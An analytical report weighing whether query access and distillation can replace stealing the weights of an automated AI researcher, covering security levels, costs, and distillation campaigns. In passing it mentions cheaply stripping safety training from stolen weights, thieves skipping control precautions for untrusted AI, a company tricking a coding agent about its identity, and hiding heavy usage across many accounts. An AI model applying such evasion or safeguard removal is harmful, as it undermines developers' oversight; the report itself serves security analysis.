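# Query access and distillation as substitutes for stealing an automated AI researcher

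## The question and the terms it uses

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does a large share of AI research with little human help. It proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and interprets the results. No company has announced a system that does all of this alone, though the leading companies have models that do a good part of it. Such a system would be valuable in an unusual way, because it would produce better AI, including better versions of itself. A company or state without one would have good reason to steal it, and much security planning at AI companies aims to prevent that theft.

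A thief may be going to unnecessary trouble, however. AI companies sell access to their models. A rival can open an account and put the model to work on its own research, or it can collect the model's answers and train a model of its own on them. If either course yields most of what a theft would, then a developer can guard its model perfectly and still lose most of the advantage. (The developer here is the company that trained the model; the rival is a company or state that wants the model's value without having trained it.)

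### How far automation has come

People use "automating AI research" to mean very different things. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary. She also describes a much weaker milestone, "adequacy", at which machines working without any people make some progress, however slow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point.

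In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company had its own models rate the work on a scale devised by the nonprofit Epoch AI. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. It adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and ran no part of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

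The 26% deserves some caution because models graded the work of models, on data that only the company holds. It is also a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, if the tasks Claude led were never the ones delaying the research, or larger, since Claude also helped with most of the rest.

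METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers spent about 11 weeks from mid-August interviewing staff and examining internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself accounted for much of the acceleration. The estimate has a wide range, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The doubling may also hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of what makes research hard. METR's understanding was that AI could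 not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of such contributions.

Even so, the estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

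By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Within weeks the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less reserved. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an interview in which he told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to upgrade themselves had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases. The two statements are compatible if AI's help became large only with the models that followed Argon, or if it replaced other sources of progress without raising the overall rate. But an interview is weaker evidence than a technical report, and Kavukcuoglu offered no measurement that would settle the matter.

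Outsiders cannot easily judge between the companies' claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies, and OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete are also self-reported. On current evidence, a copy of a leading developer's system might double the pace of some research or make no measurable difference, depending on whose system it is and which work is counted. A copy is therefore worth having, though how much it is worth is uncertain. Its value is also growing quickly if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, which is why the ways of obtaining one matter now.

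### Weights, APIs and distillation

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model without having to do the training. They can then run the model on their own computers and alter it, for instance by training it further on their own data.

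Most customers have no access to the weights. They use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and receive its responses.

The customer has bought query access, the ability to send a model requests and read its answers without holding its weights. Anyone who has typed a question into ChatGPT has had a form of it. A business with an API account can have software send requests in bulk and around the clock.

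Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In "black-box" distillation, the student learns only from the text that the teacher's API returns. "White-box" distillation also uses the teacher's internal states, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A rival who has the weights can get all of these directly.

Two kinds of computing power also need separate names, because a rival may be short of only one. Inference compute is used to run trained models, and experiment compute is used to train and test new ones. An automated researcher uses inference compute to think up an experiment and write the code, but finding out whether the idea works also requires experiment compute.

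### Three routes to the same researcher

A rival that steals the weights has the developer's model itself and can run it as often as its own inference compute allows, without anyone monitoring its use. The stolen copy won't include improvements the developer makes after the theft.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out five security levels for defending weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually defeat. Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations. SL5 should stop most of the very best organisations' top-priority operations, which get more money, staff and time.

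A rival can rent the model without a break-in by paying for query access and using it on the rival's own research problems. The rival keeps the resulting code and findings. The developer or its cloud partner supplies the inference compute, and the rival can switch to a better model whenever the developer starts selling one. But every request passes through machines the rival does not control, so the developer can read the requests where its terms allow, slow them down, or close the account.

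Distillation falls between query access and theft. The rival needs query access for long enough to gather answers, as in the campaigns that developers reported in 2026, and afterwards owns a student model that no one else can switch off. However, the student is a different model from the teacher, and how much of the teacher's ability it acquires is an empirical question. A rival can also rent the best model for its hardest problems while it trains a student for the rest.

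Know-how can also leak when rivals hire away staff, and they could steal research notes without taking any weights. Anthropic evidently takes such leaks seriously, since it redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Know-how of that kind helps a rival build its own automated researcher, whereas the three routes give it the use of one that already exists.

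### The claim and its conditions

This report examines the claim that securing the weights alone protects little if a rival could get most of the benefit of stealing them by renting or distilling the model. "Benefit" here means progress in the rival's AI research over a given period. The claim does not cover other reasons a thief might want the weights, such as running cyberattacks out of the developer's sight.

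Let *S* be the research time a rival would save by stealing the weights, and *B* the most it could save by any combination of renting and distilling. Perfect security for the weights then deprives the rival of only *S* − *B*. To use invented numbers, if theft would save twelve months and the best alternative nine, perfect security deprives the rival of three months. If the alternative would save only two, the rival loses ten, and defence should focus on the weights. The value of securing the weights therefore depends heavily on the ratio of *B* to *S*, which can't be inferred from the price of an API account.

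For *B* to come close to *S*, several things have to be true.

1. **The model is on sale.** Anthropic's 26% describes Claude at work inside Anthropic, which is an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. A developer that keeps its best model for itself leaves customers to rent and distil a weaker one. A thief who reaches the internal model faces no such limit.

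2. **The developer does not block research use.** Access controls, meaning the rules and mechanisms that decide who may query a model and for what purpose, must either fail to recognise the rival or permit what it is doing. A rival that can send only a trickle of requests, or only requests that look nothing like AI research, is not renting a researcher in any useful sense.

3. **Research skill passes through text.** A student model learns from what the answers contain. Part of a good researcher's skill lies in choosing which experiment to run and in noticing that a result looks wrong, and a model may do that work in its reasoning trace, the text it writes on the way to an answer, which developers often hide or show only in summary. Developers can also adopt output restrictions, which limit or change what answers reveal so as to make them less useful for training. If the decisive steps never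 reach the page, distillation may produce a student that writes convincing research reports and does mediocre research.

4. **The copy arrives before it is out of date.** Gathering answers and training a student take time, during which the developer moves on. METR found, as Chan and Huamani report, that Anthropic's benchmark gains over the latest year roughly matched those of the previous two. At that pace a student that trails its teacher by six months is as far behind as one that trailed by a year used to be.

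Renting depends on fewer of these conditions than distillation does. It needs the model to be on sale and the developer to let the work through. It does not need research skill to pass into another model, since the customer only wants the results, and a rented model is as current as the developer's latest release. Distillation needs all four conditions, although the developer has to let the work through only until the answers have been collected. The claim could therefore hold through renting alone, even if distilled copies turned out to be poor researchers. Keeping the best model off the market weakens both alternatives without reducing the value of the stolen weights.

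## What a rival gains by stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of training it. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model, Nevo said, usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A customer who pays to use the model also avoids the training cost, so theft is only worth the extra trouble if the thief wants to do something that a customer cannot.

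### What possession allows

A rival that steals the weights escapes the developer's monitoring, which is especially useful for AI research. A rival that rents the model has to send its code and unpublished ideas through a competitor's computers, and may lose access halfway through a project. Stealing the weights avoids both problems, and also lets the rival run the model day and night without the volume of requests alerting the developer.

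The thief can remove whatever restraints the developer trained into the model, which for an automated researcher would be any refusals to help with AI development. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, said his research group had stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable even then, but a policy report from around August 2026 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said there was still no robust way to stop people retraining a model on hazardous material once they have its weights. The thief can also read the model's full reasoning trace, because the thief's own computers generate it.

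Ladish also expected thieves to discard the developer's precautions. Developers' plans for getting useful research out of AI systems they do not fully trust require much caution, and an organisation desperate enough to steal a model may not have the patience for it. A rival that skips the checks might get results sooner, but with a higher risk that the system does something unwanted without the rival noticing.

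A rival that steals the weights can also train the model further, either to adapt it to its own code, chips and research problems or to build a better model from it. A customer can do this only if the developer sells further training as a service, and only within the developer's limits. The thief can also use white-box distillation to make smaller and cheaper student models.

The greatest advantage of theft over renting may be access to models that are not for sale. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he says took about an hour to write, Dave Banerjee sees real value in stealing a model that a developer uses only internally, provided that it speeds up AI research. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes research at OpenAI five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use in its own laboratories. He is sceptical about several other motives. A country such as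 Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, he argues, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but not if free models are only a couple of months behind.

Banerjee assumes that a thief would get the same fivefold speed-up, which might not be true. A speed-up measured inside one company depends on that company's code, staff and computing power as well as its model. A thief with less of these would probably gain less.

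### Research knowledge inside the weights

A model might also contain knowledge of how its developer builds models. Banerjee thinks that weights normally reveal little beyond the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections). He makes exceptions for a model trained on internal documents that describe the developer's methods, and for one that uses online learning, which continually updates its weights as it works. He argues that a thief could extract the developer's secrets from such a model by asking it.

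A commenter on the post objected that current frontier models do not reveal the methods used to train them, and doubted that their training data describes those methods. Even a copy taken before the last stages of training, when developers shape how a model answers, might not reveal them. The commenter thought a thief would be more likely to learn the architecture, because some file formats store a description of it along with the weights. A thief might also be able to work out some of the training data.

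The objection is persuasive for models on sale, because a developer has good reason to keep its secrets out of a model that millions of strangers can question. It has much less reason to do so for a model that only its own staff use, and training that model on the company's code, experiment logs and research discussions would be a natural way to make it a better researcher. Banerjee's exception is therefore most likely to apply to the in-house model, which is the one a thief would want.

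There is little evidence on how much weights reveal about the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research know-how, states in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but the footnote gives no example. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, especially passages that occurred many times, so a thief could in principle recover internal documents this way. A few memorized passages would still fall far short of a working training method, and neither Banerjee nor his critic cites a test in which anyone recovered such a method.

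An in-house AI agent may also get much of what it seems to know about a company's current work from files it opens during a task, and a thief who took only the weights would not have those files. Banerjee himself expects weights alone to provide little research insight. He adds that an attacker who can steal them has probably already taken many of the developer's secrets.

### What the thief still lacks

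To run stolen weights, a thief needs software that performs the right calculations in the right order and spreads them efficiently over many chips. One contributor to the online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* pointed out that the weights file lists each block of numbers with its size, and often with a revealing name, so a thief could infer much of the model's structure. Another guessed that writing the software from scratch could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new design features the model had. The same contributor recalled that it took a decent-sized effort to get Google's Gemma model working properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

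These are opinions, and the range is too wide to be much of an estimate. But the contributors, like Banerjee, also thought that anyone who could steal the weights could very likely steal the relevant code. Nevo, too, considered a missing architecture a minor obstacle compared with producing the weights. Lacking the serving software would probably delay a capable thief rather than stop it, and the delay would be longer if the thief's chips differed from the developer's.

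A rival that steals the weights would still need substantial computing power to run them as an automated research staff. Nevo called the computing power needed to run a model negligible, which was fair for someone asking a chatbot questions in 2024 but not for work on this scale. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, at half a cent per thousand tokens, it costs about $22 a day. The 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would then cost about $650,000 a day, or nearly $240 million a year, excluding the cost of processing what they read. A large state could afford that, but it would also need the chips, and any chip running an agent would be unavailable for experiments.

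Those experiments need computing power of their own, and here IFP's report gives a figure. It estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and credits export controls on chips for the gap. The estimate is hard to check, since the only source IFP gives for it is "forthcoming work". By IFP's account, the American advantage in producing computing power is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. It shrinks to ten because China can get hold of chips it did not make:

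- The US government has approved some sales, including of Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese front companies in third countries.
- Chinese companies can legally rent the most powerful American chips through cloud services abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on such chips in Thailand.

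The tenfold figure compares countries, however, and a thief would be competing with a single company. Several companies share America's computing power. If China put most of its computing power behind one project, the gap between that project and the American company it stole from might be much smaller than tenfold. The gap would be roughly tenfold if China's computing power were as divided among companies as America's.

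The thief also lacks the training data and the code that produced the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between having a model and knowing how to make one. Stolen weights give a rival an ability it can use at once, without doing any research. A stolen method doesn't give it a model to run, but can improve every model it trains afterwards, if it has the computing power, data and engineers to apply the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making models usable.

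That distinction becomes less sharp when the stolen model is an AI researcher. The rival can use the model to try to rediscover the methods that were not stolen. The model's progress will depend on experiments, which require computing power that the theft did not supply.

### Why a stolen model loses value

A stolen copy does not improve unless the thief improves it, while the alternatives keep getting better. As a tool, it is worth only as much as its lead over the best other model the rival could use, whether its own, free to download or rented. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. If so, a Chinese company that stole a frontier model would have had an equally good one about eight months later without the theft.

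The company's use of the model in the meantime could have a longer effect. Suppose the stolen model makes its research *m* times as fast as its existing tools do. It then covers the missing eight months of progress in 8/*m* months, so the theft saves it 8 − 8/*m* months. That is just under three months if *m* is 1.5 and four months if *m* is 2. This assumes the company builds its next model from scratch. If it can instead improve on the stolen weights directly, it might save nearly all of the eight months. Stealing a model that the developer was keeping for itself would save more, because that model would be further ahead to begin with.

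The training cost that a thief avoids also falls over time. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A model that is very expensive to reproduce this year will be much cheaper to match in two years.

How much it matters that a stolen model becomes outdated depends on the thief's purpose. Nevo was most worried about people using a model to do something terrible, and it makes no difference to them that a better one exists. In a contest between countries, he agreed that newer models would erode the advantage, but he thought a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A gain of years seems too large for China if its companies are only eight months behind. It is more plausible for a country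 with no leading AI company, though such a country would also have the most trouble using what it stole.

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, so it is hard for a thief to decide when to steal them. Banerjee notes that a thief may get only one good chance, because developers would tighten their security after discovering a theft. A thief who steals today's model may therefore miss next year's, but by next year the developer may have fixed the weakness that made the theft possible.

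### IFP's argument for protecting weights

IFP nevertheless concludes that the weights deserve special protection. It calls them the "crown jewels" compared with the outputs a rival can collect for distillation, and says AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing the weights. If an American company trained a model that could fully automate AI research, IFP expects foreign adversaries would make its weights a priority target, because they could use the model to automate the training of their own models.

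IFP therefore wants the US government to agree on guidelines for security at RAND's levels 4 and 5 and test them in a secure government data centre. It cites a RAND estimate that a small trial facility would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Both are small sums compared with the cost of developing frontier models.

The argument is reasonable, but IFP does not estimate how much time a theft would save. The argument is also in tension with another part of the same report, which calls computing power America's "asymmetric advantage" and warns that stolen weights could let China quickly erase the American lead. If a chip shortage holds back Chinese research now, it would also hold back a stolen AI researcher. Both claims can be true if the theft closes the gap at once and the shortage then reopens it.

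### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows roughly that course. By early 2026 in the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with the help of its model Agent-1. China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights, but its leaders wonder whether to wait for a better model. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, triples the pace. The company keeps it for internal use, so no rival can rent it, and in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals it.

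DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, has to work to get the stolen model running efficiently. By August it has trained the weights further, and its research goes ten times as fast with AI as it would with people alone. OpenBrain has built newer models in the meantime, and US research goes 25 times as fast. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. China has also lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, so DeepCent must train its own models from then on.

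The scenario also illustrates the difference between a country's computing power and a company's. In August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's computing power and China has 10%, a sevenfold gap. But OpenBrain has only 20%, and almost all of China's share is working for DeepCent, so OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent. Russia's spies also steal secrets, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no notable AI project. All these numbers are the forecasters' guesses, so they illustrate a plausible outcome of the theft but aren't evidence that it would happen.

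In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. In the scenario, AI systems went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The same report estimates that at the slower pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and later still if growth in training compute and research staff slows as the group expects. The group's timelines then became slightly shorter again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its January 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, again has China steal the weights of an Agent-2.

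The fictional theft is set in February 2027, which is still to come. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had publicly warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation against American frontier models. A theft of weights might never become public. Ladish observed that victims fail to detect most attacks by states, and Banerjee expects that a state would avoid publishing a stolen American model because of the diplomatic consequences.

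## Doing AI research through a rented model

A rival that rents a model can start using it for research as soon as the developer or a cloud company accepts payment. How much research the rival gets for its money depends on which parts of the work it still has to do itself.

### One experiment through an API

Suppose a rival's engineers suspect that they are lowering the learning rate too early when they train their models. (The learning rate sets how far each step of training moves the weights.) A better schedule might give them an equally good model for less computing power. With a rented model, testing the idea would go roughly like this:

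1. An engineer writes down the goal and a limit on how much computing power to use. An agent program on the rival's own computers sends these to the model through the API, along with the relevant parts of the training code.
2. The model replies with a plan that sets out which schedules to compare, on what sizes of test model, and how many repeats it would take to tell a real gain from chance. It then writes the code, and the agent program saves the code on the rival's machines.
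3. The rival's own chips train the test models. This can take hours or days, during which the rented model does little except check the logs for signs that a run has gone wrong.
4. The agent program sends the results to the model, which compares the schedules, looks for bugs that might explain a surprising gain, and proposes the next experiment. An engineer decides whether to run it.

The rival would keep the finding, the code and the test models even if the developer closed its account. It can use the better schedule in every model it trains afterwards. It also has a record of the rented model's answers, which it could use as training data.

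In return, the provider has received the rival's goal, much of its training code and its results, including the failures. Anyone at the provider who read the requests could learn what the rival was working on and how far it had got. The rival can reveal less by sending only fragments, for instance by asking for code that handles any schedule without specifying the one it plans to use. It would then have to do the planning itself, but it may not lose much help by doing so yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote.

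### What agents achieve at OpenAI

The most detailed public figures on how often agents succeed at such work come from a sequel that OpenAI published in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

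Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

That last weakness would hurt a thief more than a renter. Someone who steals weights must first get the model running efficiently on unfamiliar chips, which the provider does for a renter. OpenAI's agents succeeded at this kind of work only a quarter of the time. But OpenAI's own inference code is presumably harder to write than software that merely works, so the model might succeed more often for a thief with modest needs.

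OpenAI says in its September report that an AI agent classified each task by how long it would take a person and judged whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted the work by type using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

If the November estimates used the same method, they are probably more informative about engineering than about research judgment, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an idea was worth testing. The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as The Rundown AI points out, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed. The agents may have improved, or the staff may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

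A 46% success rate can still save a lot of time. Suppose an engineer needs half an hour to write the instructions for a three-hour task and check the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The task then takes 2.1 hours of the engineer's time on average. It would take 1.1 hours at a 79% success rate and 2.75 hours at 25%, which is hardly worth the trouble. The half-hour is a guess, and this calculation ignores attempts that an engineer could rescue with a correction. Such rescues are common on longer work. Between roughly February and July, more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

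The people who use the agents most had mixed opinions of them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

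Agents may already do better on research problems that come with a clear score. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for a similar time, five to seven days. A rival could give its rented agents problems of this kind and leave the vaguer ones to its staff.

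All these results come from the developers' laboratories, where staff may use models that customers can't yet buy. But the models on sale are improving too. In November, METR published a review of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What it would cost a rival

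OpenAI put the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at its API list prices. That figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating what a rival would pay. A rival with 1,000 researchers who each used that much would spend $2.4 million a day, or $600 million over 250 working days.

An organisation that worked like OpenAI would probably spend more than that, because the average must be well above the median. In August, when the median was just over $600, one researcher in ten was already using more than $7,000 a day. Udinmwen puts top users at up to $23,000 a day.

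The figure is also likely to be out of date soon. It quadrupled between mid-August and October, which fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But a rival doesn't have to keep up with that growth. OpenAI's staff don't pay list prices, so some of their usage may be worth much less than it would cost a customer.

At $600,000 a year per researcher, the agents would cost far more than many of the researchers using them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. For the same money, a Chinese company could hire three to six more junior researchers for each researcher it already has, if it could find enough good ones. A sensible rival would therefore use the model where it helps most, and might get much of the benefit at a fraction of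 the cost.

Subscriptions could greatly reduce the cost, though nobody outside the developers knows by how much. Some customers ran autonomous agents around the clock on flat-rate $200-a-month Claude plans, according to *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Claude Access, Cuts Competitor API Keys* (2026), a brief news summary. In January, Anthropic blocked the outside tools that made this possible and pushed heavy automated use towards API prices.

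One such plan for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $2.4 million a year, as much as one day at the OpenAI rate. But one plan would not provide nearly enough usage. A researcher who uses $2,400 a day uses about $50,000 a month, 250 times the price of the plan. If each plan allowed usage worth ten times its price (an assumed figure), each researcher would need 25 plans. The annual bill would fall to $60 million, but the rival would have to manage 25,000 accounts without the developer noticing.

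Some companies evidently do something similar on a smaller scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. It doesn't say how much they saved. It advises AI companies to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription.

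### The chips that come with the service

A renter uses the provider's chips, whereas a thief has to find its own. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. To match that for 1,000 researchers, a thief would need enough inference compute to run the equivalent of about 1,900 agents day and night.

Each of those agents also costs more to run than the earlier estimate of $22 a day, which left out what an agent reads. An agent reads far more than it writes, because it goes through code, logs and its own earlier work. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 for each eight-hour agent workday. This figure is rough, because it divides a median by an average and uses a list price, which includes the provider's profit. Even so, the inference compute for an automated research staff is a large expense.

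Renting is therefore especially attractive to a rival that has money but few chips. It can use all its own chips for experiments, because the rented model runs on the provider's chips. A thief with the same number of chips would have to take some away from experiments to run the stolen model. A Chinese company short of chips because of American export controls could also pay to use American chips this way without importing any. If the stolen and rented models were equally good, such a company might do more research by renting than by stealing.

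### Rivals that already rent

The same US agencies report that MiniMax, a Chinese company, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development, including "code generation, analysis, and refinement". MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The company evidently found the help useful while building a competing model, but the agencies do not estimate how much time it saved, and software development is only part of AI research.

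American rivals have done the same. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used Claude through the code editor Cursor to speed up their own development. When Anthropic cut them off in January 2026, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team, "We will get a hit on productivity", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*. This was an unusually candid admission that a competitor's product was helping xAI. Wu did not say how large the loss would be, and added that losing access would push xAI to build its own coding tools.

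At least one rival already spends sums comparable to the $600 million in the example. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. In November, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI itself refuses to serve most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to resell OpenAI's models and does not apply the same restrictions.

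Nobody has reported how much of this spending supports AI research. Lü (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Yicai that Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks that include software development. That software could be for ByteDance's own AI models, TikTok or any of its other products. The deal still shows that a large rival can afford to rent on this scale and can find a willing seller.

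### Experiments and know-how

A rented model can design an experiment in minutes, but the rival still needs computing power to run it. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets than the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the two combined.

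If a research project spends half its time waiting for experiments, a rented model that makes everything else ten times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would at most double the project's speed. OpenAI's September report likewise calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

Agents can reduce the waiting somewhat. An agent that notices a failing run early frees the chips for another experiment, and monitoring runs is the task OpenAI's agents did best. A rival with few chips might gain more from this than from faster coding. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had also grown, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

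A shortage of chips would limit a thief as well as a renter, so it lowers both *S*, the time saved by theft, and *B*, the time saved by the alternatives. This is a good reason to doubt that a rival with few chips could catch up by stealing or renting a model, but not a reason to think that stealing would work much better.

A rival would also lack the developer's code, internal documents and records of past experiments. OpenAI's staff say its agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's own research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A rented agent can read the rival's code as OpenAI's agents read OpenAI's, but it cannot look up how OpenAI solved the same problem. A thief who took only the weights would usually lack this material too.

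The rival must also learn how to use agents well, as a thief would have to. The Rundown AI observes that a competing laboratory would have to develop effective workflows, pay for repeated runs and provide enough human supervision to get useful experiments from the agents. The rival therefore can't infer from OpenAI's spending how much it needs to spend, or what it would get for each dollar.

### Rationing and loss of access

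Unlike a thief, a renter depends on the provider for continued access. Even if the provider allows requests for help with AI development, it may not have enough chips to serve everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in revenue and usage but had seen roughly 80-fold growth, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Providers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send, and a provider that is short of chips has good reason to serve its own researchers first.

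Such limits would probably not stop a large customer with a contract. The 1,900 agents in the example are about 6% of the roughly 30,000 on Anthropic's main internal platform, and Microsoft's negotiations with ByteDance suggest that it has capacity to sell. Rationing would be a greater problem for a rival that had to hide its use by spreading it across many small accounts.

Access can also end with little warning. The State of AI lists several cases. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude, because OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. That summer Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over benchmarking, and xAI's engineers lost theirs the following January. Political pressure could also end access. Within a day of the news about ByteDance, US lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's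 *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

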